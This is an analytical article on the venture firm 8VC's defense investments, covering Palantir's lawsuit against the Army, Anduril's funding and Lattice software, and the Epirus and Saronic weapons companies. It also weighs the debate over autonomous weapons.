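# 8VC's defense-technology investments: Palantir's influence, Anduril and the debate over autonomous weapons

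## Palantir and the investment approach 8VC took from it

8VC is a venture capital firm based in Austin, Texas. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, started it in 2015 after the breakup of Formation 8, a firm he had founded with two partners. Fifteen of Formation 8's 25 employees came with him. 8VC invests in healthcare, logistics and business software as well as defense. Its defense holdings include Anduril, a weapons maker it backed in 2017, and Epirus and Saronic, which it helped start. It was managing about $8 billion when the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist interviewed one of its partners in *We want to build the next Rafael*.

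A venture capital firm pools money from institutions and wealthy people and buys shares in young private companies. It gets the money back only when it can sell those shares, either to another company or to the public through a stock listing. Private companies sell new shares in funding rounds, which are named in order as seed, Series A, Series B and so on. The price in a round implies a valuation for the whole company. If investors pay $100 million for a tenth of the shares, the valuation is $1 billion, including the new money. Investors call a private company worth $1 billion or more a unicorn.

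A prime contractor, or prime, is a company such as Lockheed Martin that contracts directly with the government for major weapons programs. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A drone that flies itself to an area but waits for a person to approve the strike does not meet this definition.

### Palantir's beginnings

Palantir grew out of fraud detection work at PayPal, where Lonsdale had been an intern. PayPal's staff had learned to catch fraud by analyzing large volumes of payment data. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Lonsdale, his mentor Peter Thiel, Alex Karp, Stephen Cohen and Nathan Gettings set out to apply the same kind of analysis to intelligence work. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture fund, invested early, and many of the first customers were intelligence agencies. In the 2023 essay *Our Duties as Defense Technologists*,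 Lonsdale dates the founding to 2003. Other accounts give 2004, the year he began work on a prototype.

The company's main early product, Gotham, brings together records that government agencies keep in separate databases and in different formats. Without it, an analyst may not notice that the same phone number appears in two files. With Gotham, the analyst can search the combined records, see the links between them on a screen and follow them. Palantir has sold it to government and private customers since 2009. Gotham is a finished product that many customers license, whereas much government software is custom-built for one agency. That difference was central to Palantir's later dispute with the Army.

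Lonsdale left his job at Palantir in 2009 but kept a stake and an advisory role. In May 2016, a few weeks before Palantir sued the Army, Fortune (2016) still described him as an adviser with no part in daily operations. It put the company's private valuation at more than $20 billion.

### The suit against the Army

The suit relied on the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which requires federal agencies to buy commercial products "to the maximum extent practicable". The reasoning is that buying a proven product spares the government the cost and delay of developing its own. An agency must research the market before it asks for bids, then use that research to determine whether a commercial product meets its needs, or could do so if the product were modified or the agency adjusted its requirements to a reasonable extent. The legal definition of "commercial" is broad, and both sides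 agreed that Gotham met it.

The facts come from the Federal Circuit's 2018 opinion in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*. The Army's system for processing weather data and intelligence from many kinds of sensor had a data architecture more than ten years old, and in 2014 the Army began planning a replacement. A study it had commissioned from MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, recommended buying a commercial cloud service and a ready-made data platform and then adding to them. An internal Army analysis in July 2015 also supported a mix of commercial software and custom tools.

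Meanwhile, Palantir answered repeated Army requests for information by saying that the Army could buy the core of the system instead of building it. The company offered a fixed price and cited 25 deployments across the major commands of the Marine Corps, with more than 15,000 accounts at peak. It also complained that the Army was asking bidders about their ability to run a large software project instead of asking what software already existed. Army reviewers judged that Palantir could supply the data management and part of two other functions.

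But Army officials concluded in a market research report, also from July 2015, that the effort "cannot be procured as a commercial product". They named three features that they said the market lacked, but gave no analysis to support this. That December the Army asked for bids for a single contractor to design, develop and integrate the new system. The government would reimburse the contractor's costs on the first order.

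Palantir first protested to the Government Accountability Office, an arm of Congress that hears contract disputes, and lost there in May 2016. It sued in the Court of Federal Claims on June 30. The next day the government issued a formal determination that the Army needed a non-commercial item, although the law required that decision before the request for bids went out. In November Judge Marian Blank Horn ruled for Palantir and barred the Army from awarding the contract until it had complied with the act.

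The government appealed, arguing that Horn had added duties to the statute by writing that the Army should have "fully investigated" or "evaluated" commercial options, when the act only uses the word "determine". It also argued that she had failed to presume, as courts normally do, that officials had acted properly. The Federal Circuit rejected both arguments in September 2018. The judges read Horn's various verbs as synonyms for "determine". On the presumption, they accepted that no rule requires an agency to write down its determination, but held that a court must have enough information to see that the agency made one. The Army had received repeated notice that commercial products might do the job and had dismissed them with almost no explanation.

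The ruling was a real but narrow victory for Palantir. The judges found that Gotham might do everything the Army wanted and that the Army had to check, but they did not find that it could, and the ruling did not give Palantir the contract. Its wider importance was in what it would require of other agencies. *Palantir* (2018), an advisory that the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote for clients days after the ruling, called it possibly among the most significant procurement precedents of the decade.

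Alex Moore, Palantir's first employee and now a partner at 8VC, gave Calcalist a different account of the case. He said Palantir had to sue its own client because it had provided software and the military "did not pay". Palantir's suit was a pre-award protest, not a claim for payment. Nobody had yet won the contract, so the Army owed nothing under it. Both sides also agreed that the government had previously bought Gotham on commercial terms. Moore may have been thinking of an earlier grievance, or he may have been simplifying for a newspaper. He also placed the suit at Palantir's beginning, although the company was by then more than a decade old.

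Another part of Moore's account has better support. He said that people in the field valued the software while the Pentagon, under the influence of a "cartel" of old contractors, tried to block it. Palantir did have support inside the military. The court file included three requests for its platform from Defense Department personnel, who wrote in one, from February 2015, that it met all their requirements. The court rulings offer less support for the cartel claim. Judge Horn listed bad faith among the issues at the head of the Court of Federal Claims' *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2016), but the judgment, which was upheld on appeal, rests on the Army's failure to do the analysis. The appeal judges made no finding that rival contractors had steered the decision.

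### What carried over into 8VC

The clearest link between the two firms is Moore. In an undated profile on its website, 8VC lists him as a member of Palantir's board and as working on defense and on the Build Program, through which 8VC starts companies with founders it recruits. 8VC says he was Palantir's director of operations while it grew from one room to 350 people and $100 million in sales. He also sits on the boards of three younger companies that sell to the same customer as Palantir. They are Epirus, Saronic and Chaos Industries, a defense company in which 8VC led investment.

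8VC also took from Palantir a view of how the government behaves as a customer. In a December 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, Lonsdale called Palantir "the worst thing to build", because the government would not let new competitors in and sometimes, even after Palantir had won, used an alternative that cost ten times as much. He blamed the prime contractors, which merged after the Cold War and in his view became slow and bureaucratic. But he also thought that Palantir, the rocket company SpaceX and then Anduril had changed the minds of some generals, admirals and members of the congressional armed services committees, so that a new company could now hope to become a prime contractor. According to the conference organizer iConnections, he said in a 2026 talk in Miami that a defense startup must build two companies, one for the technology and one for Washington.

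In *Lonsdale Nonprofit Lobbies on Defense Policy Tied to His Investments*, written for the news site Sludge, the journalist David Moore (2026) used tax returns, lobbying disclosures and Virginia business records to trace a defense lobbying operation tied to Lonsdale. (David Moore is not Alex Moore of 8VC.) Lonsdale founded the Cicero Institute, a think tank best known for its work on homelessness. Its political arm lobbies Congress and the Pentagon on defense spending and procurement under the name American Phalanx. It uses a lobbying firm, Anchor & Arrow, that also represents Palantir and many companies in 8VC's portfolio. Anchor & Arrow is another name for Arpinum, a company that Lonsdale controls. The Cicero Institute paid Arpinum more than $11.4 million from 2021 through 2024 for services and reimbursements. How much of that went to defense lobbying is unclear, and the institute did not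 answer David Moore's questions.

These lobbyists' requests closely resemble what Palantir told the Army in 2014. In January 2025 Lonsdale and John Noonan, a lobbyist at Anchor & Arrow, published an essay arguing that federal purchasing rules favor traditional contractors and hold back newer ones. Anduril has asked the Pentagon to move away from contracts that cover a company's costs and add a fee. Alex Moore tells the story of Palantir's lawsuit when he explains the market to founders, but the suit did not necessarily cause all this, since many companies lobby without having sued anyone.

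The firm's own explanation of why it invests in defense is grander, and it has changed over time. The earliest full version is *Reboot Defense with Technological Innovation*, an October 2018 post on behalf of 8VC by a partner whom Lonsdale had first approached in March 2017. The partner argued that new technology makes it easier for individuals, small groups and states to do harm, and that "Western civilization will be vulnerable" if the tools for inflicting damage spread faster than the tools for defending societies. 8VC would therefore start and fund defense companies and work with the innovation units of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, consistent with the rule of law and the protection of privacy.

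This is a reasonable argument for building defenses, but it makes a stronger case for a system that brings down hostile drones than for an armed drone. The partner gave no test for telling defensive technology from offensive technology, and perhaps none exists, because much military equipment can serve either purpose. If so, a promise to favor defensive technology does little to limit what the firm may fund.

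In the 2023 essay, Lonsdale attributed his return to defense to concern about China. After Palantir he had not wanted to start another defense company or spend more time in Washington's political fights. By the mid-2010s, he and others in technology had grown alarmed at Xi Jinping's rule and at the number of talented Chinese engineers going into military work. "We realized it was our duty to get back in", he wrote, and he listed the companies that followed, beginning with Anduril in 2017 and continuing with Epirus, Saronic and Chaos Industries. The dates are consistent with his account, but the 2018 post, written much closer to the events, mentions only "adversaries" and "state actors", not China. This does not disprove his account, since an investor may worry about China without saying so in a blog post, but it means that the evidence for the China motive is his own recollection, from a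 time when worry about China had become common in both parties.

Other claims in the essay deserve the same caution. Lonsdale wrote that Palantir helped the government prevent dozens of attacks and "eliminate thousands of terrorists", but he named no cases. He also counted six defense unicorns from recent decades, excluding SpaceX, and credited himself with starting two of them. The company names are easy to check, but how much he did to start those two would have to be checked against each company's history.

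### The rule against pushing the country towards war

The most unusual part of the essay is Lonsdale's warning about weapons investors like himself, who rarely make the case against themselves so clearly. He wrote that anyone with a significant financial interest in defense businesses will feel some incentive, even if slight, "toward a more militaristic posture". He added that he had seen this many times and that nobody is immune. He also quoted at length from President Eisenhower's 1961 farewell address, which warned about the influence of the military-industrial complex.

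From this he concluded that decisions about war and peace belong to the people and their elected representatives. Defense investors may promote the best technology for deterring and defeating adversaries, but their advocacy "must not influence the posture of the country towards war". This is best read as a rule against pushing the country towards fighting, rather than against having any say on its stance, because Lonsdale went on to say that he wants to promote "a program of peace" at the political level when a just peace is possible.

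He offered little to enforce it. The essay raises good questions about how long founders should own large stakes, who should sit on boards and what incentives directors should have, but leaves them open. His personal answer is to build a company quickly, scale it successfully and "eventually exit" into good hands. A venture capital firm has to sell its shares eventually anyway, so 8VC would not have to do anything differently. The incentive would also remain while the company is growing and needs orders. That leaves self-awareness as the safeguard, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

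The lobbying that David Moore uncovered does not break the rule. It concerned how the Pentagon spends and buys, where Lonsdale had openly said he wanted more competition. Having a think tank lobby under a second name, through a firm its founder controls, fits oddly with his call for self-awareness about incentives, but the disclosures, as Moore reports them, contain no request for a war.

Lonsdale's remark of January 2026 is harder to reconcile with it. On January 3, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The next day, Lonsdale reposted another X user's statement that "Commies" should be blown up. Responsible Statecraft's *US weapons stocks booming, CEOs gloating after Maduro toppled* quotes the comment he added: "Exactly. What did you think founding Palantir was supposed to be about?" The magazine, published by the Quincy Institute and critical of US military interventions,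 describes the other user's post as being about communists in the Western Hemisphere.

On the sensible reading of his own rule, Lonsdale's reply looks like a small breach. He cheered for force, and tied it by name to a defense company he had founded, on a weekend when further attacks were still possible. President Trump had said he was willing to order another wave if the remaining Venezuelan leaders did not comply, and he and his secretary of state had suggested that other Latin American countries could be next. Palantir's shares rose almost 3.7 percent that Monday, along with those of most large weapons makers. In Lonsdale's defense, the capture had already happened, so he was not lobbying for it, and a one-line reply on social media is a poor guide to anyone's considered view.

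The remark also differs from Lonsdale's earlier account of Palantir's founding. In 2023 he wrote that the company's first products were for collecting intelligence, preventing attacks and hunting terrorists after September 11. He mentioned communists in that essay only when discussing China's role a decade later. Responsible Statecraft reported no explanation from him. *Why the World Needs Palantir*, a clip of an interview with the talk-show host Dave Rubin that went online in June 2026, covers PayPal, civil liberties, global threats and government fraud, which is much closer to his 2023 account.

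## Anduril, which 8VC backed in 2017

Anduril Industries, based in Costa Mesa, California, makes drones, missiles, surveillance towers and the software that connects them. It was founded in April 2017 by five people, three of whom had worked at Palantir. Brian Schimpf, now the chief executive, and Matt Grimm brought their defense experience from Palantir, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote when it invested (a16z, 2019). Trae Stephens had already left Palantir for Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. The other two founders were Joe Chen, who had served in the military, and Palmer Luckey, who had created the Oculus virtual-reality headset and sold his company to Facebook.

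Stephens had been looking for a defense startup for Founders Fund to back. He thought it ridiculous that almost no venture-funded company apart from Palantir and SpaceX worked closely with the government. He had trouble finding a defense startup in Silicon Valley, so he helped start one.

### What 8VC put in

There is good evidence that 8VC was an early investor in Anduril, but few details are available. *Secretive Defense Tech Startup Anduril Reaches Unicorn Status* (Marinova, 2019) lists 8VC among seven investors that had supplied about $58.5 million before the September 2019 funding round. *Anduril Stock*, a page from Nasdaq Private Market, a marketplace for private shares, lists two rounds before then, a $17 million seed round in July 2017 and a $41 million Series A in September 2018. Together they raised $58 million, almost exactly Marinova's total, so 8VC very probably invested in one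 or both.

The year 2017 comes from Joe Lonsdale's 2023 essay. If he meant the year 8VC invested, and not just the year Anduril began, 8VC was almost certainly in the seed round. His *Biography* calls him an early backer of Anduril but gives no date or amount. It also lists Oculus, so he had backed Luckey before. The sizes of 8VC's first investment and current stake are undisclosed.

8VC invested early in Anduril but, on the public record, had no part in founding it. Sacra's *The biggest mistake defense startups make* credits the first check to Ross Fubini of the venture firm XYZ, and Founders Fund led the seed round. Investing still took some nerve, because most venture capitalists around 2017 considered defense a bad business, with sales that took years and expensive hardware products. 8VC later bought more shares in rounds led by other investors. It was one of eight investors that Anduril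 (2021) named in its Series D and one of 16 that C4ISRNET (2022) listed in the Series E.

Founders Fund's role was much larger. One of its partners co-founded Anduril and now chairs the company, and the firm has invested in every round. It put about $400 million into the 2024 Series F, according to Bloomberg's *Thiel-Backed Defense Startup Gets Funding at $14 Billion Value* (2024). *With massive funding round and $31 billion valuation* (Mathews, 2025) reported that the firm put in $1 billion a year later, its largest check ever. The Information used financial documents to put the firm's share of the 2026 round at about $624 million, which brought its total to at least $2.6 billion. That is nearly a quarter of the roughly $11.3 billion Anduril has raised from investors, and about a third of the assets 8VC managed when Calcalist described it.

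Bloomberg also wrote that Luckey founded Anduril with financing from Palantir. It seems to have meant Founders Fund, since Marinova's list of early investors does not include Palantir, whose contribution to Anduril was people.

### What an early stake could be worth

Suppose an investor owned 1% of Anduril just after the Series B in 2019, when the company was worth $1 billion, and never bought or sold another share. The stake would have been worth $10 million at the time. The 1% figure is invented to give a sense of scale and is not an estimate of 8VC's holding.

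Each time Anduril sold new shares, the investor owned a smaller part of a more valuable company. The reduction equals the new money divided by the valuation. In the Series C, for which Dealroom's *Anduril* gives $200 million at a valuation of $1.9 billion, new shares made up 10.5% of the company. The old shares made up the other 89.5%, so a 1% stake became 0.895%. The same calculation for each later round gives these results:

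| Round | Announced | New money | Valuation | Stake afterwards | Value of stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series B | September 2019 | $120 million | $1.0 billion | 1.00% | $10 million |
| Series C | July 2020 | $200 million | $1.9 billion | 0.89% | $17 million |
| Series D | June 2021 | $450 million | $4.6 billion | 0.81% | $37 million |
| Series E | December 2022 | $1.48 billion | $8.48 billion | 0.67% | $57 million |
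| Series F | August 2024 | $1.5 billion | $14 billion | 0.59% | $83 million |
| Series G | June 2025 | $2.5 billion | $30.5 billion | 0.55% | $167 million |
| Series H | May 2026 | $5 billion | $61 billion | 0.50% | $306 million |

The calculation needs valuations that include the new money. Anduril said its Series D figure did, and Bloomberg said the same of the Series F. For the Series E, Rodriguez (2022), in *Anduril Industries Raises $1.48B, Nearly Doubles Valuation*, gives $8.48 billion without saying whether that includes the new money. But Axios' *Anduril now valued at $14 billion, set to build autonomous weapons factories* (2024) put the Series F price 65% above the previous round with new money included, which matches the increase from $8.48 billion to $14 billion. The last two rows assume that their valuations also include new money, and the result would barely change if they didn't.

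Anduril's valuation rose 61-fold, while the stake's value rose about 31-fold. The stake's actual gain would be somewhat lower because the table leaves out the shares Anduril gives to employees. An investor who bought in 2017 or 2018 would have done better, since the valuation quadrupled between 2018 and the Series B. 8VC's return also depends on how much it added in 2021 and 2022 and whether it has sold any shares.

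### Who pays for development

Much of the traditional defense industry works on cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays the contractor's allowable costs as the work goes on and adds a fee. Suppose a contractor expects to spend $100 million developing a drone and negotiates a fee of $8 million. If the work costs $150 million, the government pays $158 million and the contractor still earns its fee. Critics, including Anduril, argue that this gives contractors little reason to hurry or economize. The argument for cost-plus contracts is that nobody can predict the cost of a new submarine or bomber, and a sensible company might refuse to build one at a fixed price.

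Anduril's founders chose to fund development with investors' money and then sell the government a finished product. Lightspeed's *Anduril*, a page by one of those investors, describes this as not waiting "for customers to tell them what they need". For example, Anduril's engineers came up with the Anvil, a small drone that rams other drones, over a weekend. They built a working prototype and sent the Pentagon a video, and the military then placed a small order for testing. Anduril spent two years on the Roadrunner, a jet-powered interceptor that can land and fly again if it does not hit anything, before unveiling it in December 2023. By then a US customer had ordered hundreds, for low hundreds of thousands of dollars each.

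This is what Palantir had wanted the Army to do with Gotham, applied to hardware. It moves the risk of a failed project from taxpayers to shareholders, which benefits the government. But Anduril has to recover its development spending through its prices, including what it spent on products nobody bought, and a customer who sees only the price cannot easily tell what a product cost to make. Lightspeed says the approach saves taxpayers money, but offers no comparison to support the claim.

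Anduril prefers to fund its own projects, but customers share the cost of some of the largest. Australia's navy signed a $100 million contract with the company in 2022 to develop and build three large undersea drones, the first versions of the Ghost Shark. In January 2024, the US Air Force hired Anduril and four other companies to develop uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside its fighters.

### How Lattice works

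Nearly all of Anduril's products depend on Lattice, its software for combining sensor data and directing uncrewed systems. For example, each of its surveillance towers on the Mexican border carries a radar, a camera and a thermal imager. When something moves, each sensor detects it separately, as a radar return, a shape in a picture or a patch of heat. Lattice uses machine learning to classify the object, for instance as a person or a vehicle. It then merges the readings that belong to the same object into a track, a running record of what the object probably is, where it is and where it is going.

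Towers, drones and other devices share tracks over a mesh network, in which each device can pass data to its neighbors without a central hub. An operator therefore sees one map, with one mark for each object, instead of a wall of video feeds. Marinova reported that the system helped border agents catch 55 people in ten weeks during an early trial in Texas. That figure does not measure how many people the towers missed or how often they raised false alarms.

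In a September 2020 exercise at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, the Air Force used Anduril's Lattice software to practice defending against simulated Russian cruise missiles. Lattice combined data from Air Force systems and detection towers, tracked possible missiles and alerted users. A user then decided whether a track was hostile and how to respond, using a list of options from the software.

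How much the operator decides after that varies by product. The Anvil finds its target by computer vision after launch, and the operator can order it to ram. With the Bolt-M, a backpack-sized drone that carries up to three pounds of explosive, the operator picks a target and an angle of attack and can then leave the rest to the drone. Used this way, the Bolt-M is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has selected the target, even if nobody steers the final approach. But the distinction is narrow, because software that can recognize a vehicle well enough to follow it could probably also choose one from a group. Whether a person makes that choice depends largely on how the weapon is set up and used.

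### Sales, contracts and factories

Anduril's sales doubled to $1 billion in 2024, by the company's own account, and more than doubled again to $2.2 billion in 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Raises $5 Billion In New Round; Company Valuation At $61 Billion*. Washington Technology's *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round* (2026) quotes a letter to investors in which Schimpf said the workforce had nearly doubled and that twice as many products as before had moved from development into large-scale production. The first production Ghost Shark reached the Australian navy in November 2025, ahead of schedule. Anduril's uncrewed fighter, the Fury, first flew on October 31, 2025, about two months after its rival from General Atomics.

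In March 2026 the US Army combined 120 separate procurements from Anduril into one ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, according to Built In's *Anduril’s AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever*. That figure is the most the Army can order under the contract, and the Army has not promised to spend it. Spending the full amount would average $2 billion a year, a little less than Anduril's total sales in 2025.

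Orders under an earlier contract fell far short of its ceiling. In February 2025 Anduril took over Microsoft's project to make augmented-reality headsets for soldiers, which Mathews described that June as worth up to $22 billion for some 120,000 headsets. The Army has since decided to field none of the roughly 10,000 units already developed and has moved the work to a new prototyping program. Microsoft designed the headset, so the Army's decision is weak evidence about Anduril's engineering.

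In October 2026 Anduril went into shipbuilding. *White House, Anduril announce plans for new ‘software-defined’ shipyard* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Navy had awarded it a contract worth up to $2.9 billion towards a yard in Baltimore County, Maryland. Anduril plans to add $3.7 billion of its own, more than its total sales in 2025. The yard will make parts of Virginia-class attack submarines and deliver them to the established builders, Electric Boat and Newport News Shipbuilding, for final assembly. Anduril expects work there to begin in 2030 and is starting sooner on simpler parts, such as torpedo tubes, at a site in California.

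The yard complicates the story of Anduril as a startup trying to replace the major defense contractors, because Anduril will be a supplier to two of the oldest companies in the business, on a submarine they already build. The Navy will pay up to 44% of the initial cost. Anduril's president, Chris Brose, argued that the country knows how to bend steel but lacks capacity, and that software can help by splitting skilled jobs into simpler tasks that more people can do. His argument is plausible, but Anduril has not yet shown that this approach works on a submarine.

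Two other announcements came the same month. Defense News' *US arms firm Anduril could make interceptors in Europe, executive says* (2026) covered Steelfin, a new family of surface-to-air missiles. Harper's *Anduril expanding into laptop manufacturing in partnership with Qualcomm* (2026) reported on BlueChip, a line of computers that the two companies plan to market first to government and military customers.

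Investors have continued to bid the price up. In July 2026 Anduril was discussing a new round at about $100 billion, according to *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026). *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (Dina, 2026) reported that in October Anduril arranged for employees to sell $1.3 billion of their shares at a $90 billion valuation. Selling existing shares dilutes nobody, so the imaginary 0.5% stake would now be worth about $450 million. That valuation is roughly 41 times Anduril's 2025 sales, which only makes sense if sales keep growing fast for years. Luckey has said that Anduril is certain to list on the stock market eventually, and a listing would give 8VC and the other early investors an easy way to sell.

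### Reported failures

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported a series of setbacks for Anduril. During a Navy test off California that May, more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice stopped working, and sailors warned afterwards of a risk to life. A mechanical problem damaged a Fury's engine in a ground test that summer. In August a test of the Anvil started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Soldiers of Ukraine's security service stopped using the Altius, an attack drone, in 2024 after finding that it crashed and missed its targets.

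Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons development, that its engineers were making progress and that the incidents did not point to fundamental flaws. This is a fair answer for the engine and the fire, since a company that tests early and often will break things, and it is better to find faults on a test range than in a war. The problems with the boats are more worrying, because Lattice's main purpose is to coordinate many machines at once. The reply is weakest on Ukraine, where soldiers were already using the Altius and gave up on it. Russian jamming has defeated many other Western drones there, but Anduril had promised customers finished products that work.

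The border towers have also drawn criticism. In September 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that more than 1,050 people had died within range of US surveillance towers since 2015, and blamed broken equipment, failed detection and alerts that agents did not act on. The early count of 55 captures left out people like these, who went undetected or received no help. The deaths cannot all be attributed to Anduril, because it was founded in 2017 and other companies also supply towers.

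## Epirus, Saronic and Chaos Industries: companies 8VC helped start or led investment in

Through its Build Program, 8VC helped start Epirus, which makes a microwave weapon against drones, and Saronic, which makes drone boats. By contrast, it invested in Anduril after others had founded it. 8VC also led investment in Chaos Industries, a radar maker whose co-founder John Tenet had earlier co-founded Epirus.

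### How the Build Program works

8VC's partners usually start with something that an industry or a government department needs and nobody sells, which they notice while looking at companies to invest in. They then look for a person to build it. According to *Build Program*, 8VC's own description, that person is often an entrepreneur-in-residence, who works with the partners until there is a company to run. Some entrepreneurs bring their own ideas. 8VC then spends 12 to 18 months assembling a team, checking the idea and finding the first customers, according to EverythingStartups' *8VC Closes $1.5B Fund 7, Its Largest Fund to Date* (2026). The company launches with money, staff and some demand.

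Saronic is the clearest example of a company 8VC helped start. Dino Mavrookas, a former Navy SEAL turned private-equity investor, joined 8VC as an entrepreneur-in-residence for defense. He and the firm's defense team studied what the military lacked, then developed the idea for Saronic. They hired managers from Anduril, Northrop Grumman, Tesla and the Marine Corps, and Saronic launched its first product within a year.

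8VC is vaguer about Epirus. It writes that it "helped to build" the company around experienced people, but doesn't say whose idea the weapon was. It also dates Epirus to 2017, a year earlier than the company does. Epirus (2025) calls Lonsdale its founder in the announcement of a funding round that 8VC co-led. This supports his claim to have started the company, though a company would be unlikely to contradict a lead investor about this.

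EverythingStartups, a newsletter, says the program usually gets 25 to 30% of 8VC's capital. 8VC gives no figure in its own description, so this one deserves some caution. The newsletter reported in July 2026 that 8VC had closed its seventh main fund at $1.5 billion, its largest. The sixth fund closed at $998 million in March 2025, and the fifth, from 2023, was $880 million. At 25 to 30%, the program would get $375 million to $450 million of the new fund. That is enough to start many companies, but a single weapons maker can spend more than that before it makes a profit, so other investors have to supply most of the later money.

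8VC counts 42 companies founded since 2018, while the newsletter counts at least 28. Many of them work in healthcare, finance or logistics.

### Epirus and its microwave weapon

Epirus, based in Torrance, California, makes Leonidas, a high-power microwave weapon. The wires and circuit boards inside a drone act as small antennas, so a strong microwave pulse induces voltages in chips designed for only a few volts. The flight computer or motor controllers reset or burn out, and the drone falls.

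Most other defenses deal with one drone at a time, so an attacker with many cheap drones can overwhelm them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a laser needs five seconds to burn through each drone and 49 arrive together. Destroying them all would take just over four minutes, and a drone flying at 20 meters a second covers almost five kilometers in that time. A microwave beam is wide enough to hit every drone inside it at once, and it needs only electricity, so it does not run out of ammunition.

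Leonidas generates its pulse with many small gallium nitride amplifiers arranged in a panel. Software steers and shapes the combined beam by adjusting the timing of each amplifier's signal. The main weakness is range, because the beam spreads as it travels and its strength falls with the square of the distance. Having the same effect on a drone twice as far away takes four times the power or a much tighter beam. The beam can also damage friendly electronics in its path.

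On August 26, 2025, Epirus demonstrated Leonidas at Camp Atterbury, Indiana, to invited officials from the US government and nine allied countries. Epirus (2025) reported that the weapon disabled all 61 drones flown against it. It first stopped two groups of three coming from opposite directions, turning its beam from one group to the other. When two drones flew close together, it brought down the one an audience member had picked, left the other flying, and then disabled that one too. It next brought down a single drone inside a chosen safe zone and stopped three more at different ranges at once. Finally, one pulse disabled 49 drones of two types flying together.

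*Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025), by Axios, the only news outlet present, confirms the last result and describes the 49 quadcopters as the largest group the weapon had faced. This is good evidence that one pulse can disable dozens of small drones. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 61 drones amounted to only about seven engagements. A weapon that worked 65% of the time would succeed in all seven about once in 20 tries. Epirus also chose the drones and ran the event, working within the site's range limits and aiming to give the audience something to see. An enemy might shield its drones or spread them out so that fewer are in the beam at once. However, the weapon was a 2022 design, and Epirus expects the next generation to more than double the range.

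Five months before the demonstration, 8VC and Washington Harbour Partners led a $250 million Series D, which brought the total Epirus had raised to more than $550 million. The tank maker General Dynamics Land Systems also invested. In October 2026, WebWire's *Epirus Leonidas Named One of TIME's Best Inventions of 2026* described Epirus as a portfolio company of I Squared Capital, another large investor.

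The Army has been the main customer. In early 2023 it awarded Epirus a $66 million contract, for which the company delivered four prototypes. *Army Puts $43M Bet On Next Gen Leonidas High Power Microwave* (Tegler, 2025) reports that the Army sent some to the Middle East in 2024 and some to the Indo-Pacific in 2025. In July 2025 Epirus (2025) announced a second Army contract, worth $43.55 million, for two new-generation systems. That is almost $22 million each, although the price includes tests, support equipment and spares. Although each shot is cheap, a system at that price saves money only if it replaces a large number of missiles.

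The Marine Corps wants a version for its vehicles, including uncrewed ones. Seapower's *U.S. Marine Corps Awards Epirus $11 Million Contract for HAVOC Program* (2026) lists training and an option for a second system among the terms. An Epirus spokesperson told Sanchez that delivery would come in the second quarter of 2027 (*Epirus announces new contract with US Marine Corps*, 2026).

These are still small orders for prototypes, and Epirus has competition. The Army awarded AeroVironment, an older drone maker, $464.8 million for laser weapons in September 2026. Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards AeroVironment nearly $500M contract for laser weapons*, reported that AeroVironment called it the first US production contract for directed-energy weapons. A month earlier, the Army had hired ThinKom to build a mobile microwave prototype, according to SatNews' *ThinKom Awarded $49 Million U.S. Army OTA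 Contract* (2026). A speaker quoted by Janes said the Army was pursuing both its own microwave weapon and a commercial one, and had "previously worked with Epirus".

The Pentagon is still interested in Leonidas, and in October 2026 it chose the weapon for a congressionally ordered trial of counter-drone systems at US bases. The other three systems are lasers (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*). The military will measure performance and cost in daily use, which should give better evidence about Leonidas than any event Epirus stages. One question is whether Leonidas is safe to use near aircraft. Epirus's chief executive, Andy Lowery, wants to sell it to airports, but the Federal Aviation Administration based its finding of minimal risk to air traffic on a test of a laser rather than Leonidas (*Pentagon Selects Four Directed-Energy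 Systems for Counter-Drone Pilot Program*, 2026).

### Saronic's drone boats

Saronic, founded in 2022 and based in Austin, makes boats that sail without a crew. The smallest, the Spyglass, is six feet long. The 14-foot Cutlass has ten times the Spyglass's range and five times its payload. Both sailed in a Navy exercise in 2024. The 24-foot Corsair can carry 1,000 pounds over 1,000 nautical miles. The same hull can take different equipment, such as cameras, radios or weapons, so the Navy can use one boat for different jobs, such as watching a strait.

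8VC describes Saronic's boats as having "mission-level autonomy", which suggests an operator sets the task and the software determines how to carry it out. A boat that steers itself is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, because a person may still choose every target. 8VC also writes that the boats help "detect, monitor, and neutralize" threats, but does not explain who decides to neutralize one. That depends on what the boat carries and on its operators' orders.

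Saronic raised $600 million in February 2025 at a valuation of $4 billion, then $1.75 billion in 2026. The Navy signed an agreement with Saronic in 2025, worth up to $392 million, for production of the Corsair.

Drone boats built by Saronic and its rival BlackSea Technologies collided in a Navy test off California in July 2025, two months after the test in which boats running Anduril's Lattice stopped working. One boat had stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, the other struck it, rode up over its deck and fell back into the water. Reuters, which obtained video of the collision and identified the builders, attributed the accident to software failure and human error. A stationary boat is one of the easier things for a self-steering vessel to avoid, so the accident is a poor sign for the Navy's plan to run many such boats together, whichever company was more at fault.

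Saronic's boats did better in the Gulf. On June 8, 2026, during an uneasy ceasefire with Iran, a US Army Apache helicopter went down off Oman. ABC News' *Unmanned drone boat rescues 2 US crew members* (2026) reports that a Navy Corsair drone boat located the two crew members, who climbed aboard. It carried them to another spot on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up. They were safe within about two hours, in what US officials called the first rescue of its kind. MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026) identifies Saronic as the boat's maker and says the military chose this boat because it was nearby and able to do the job.

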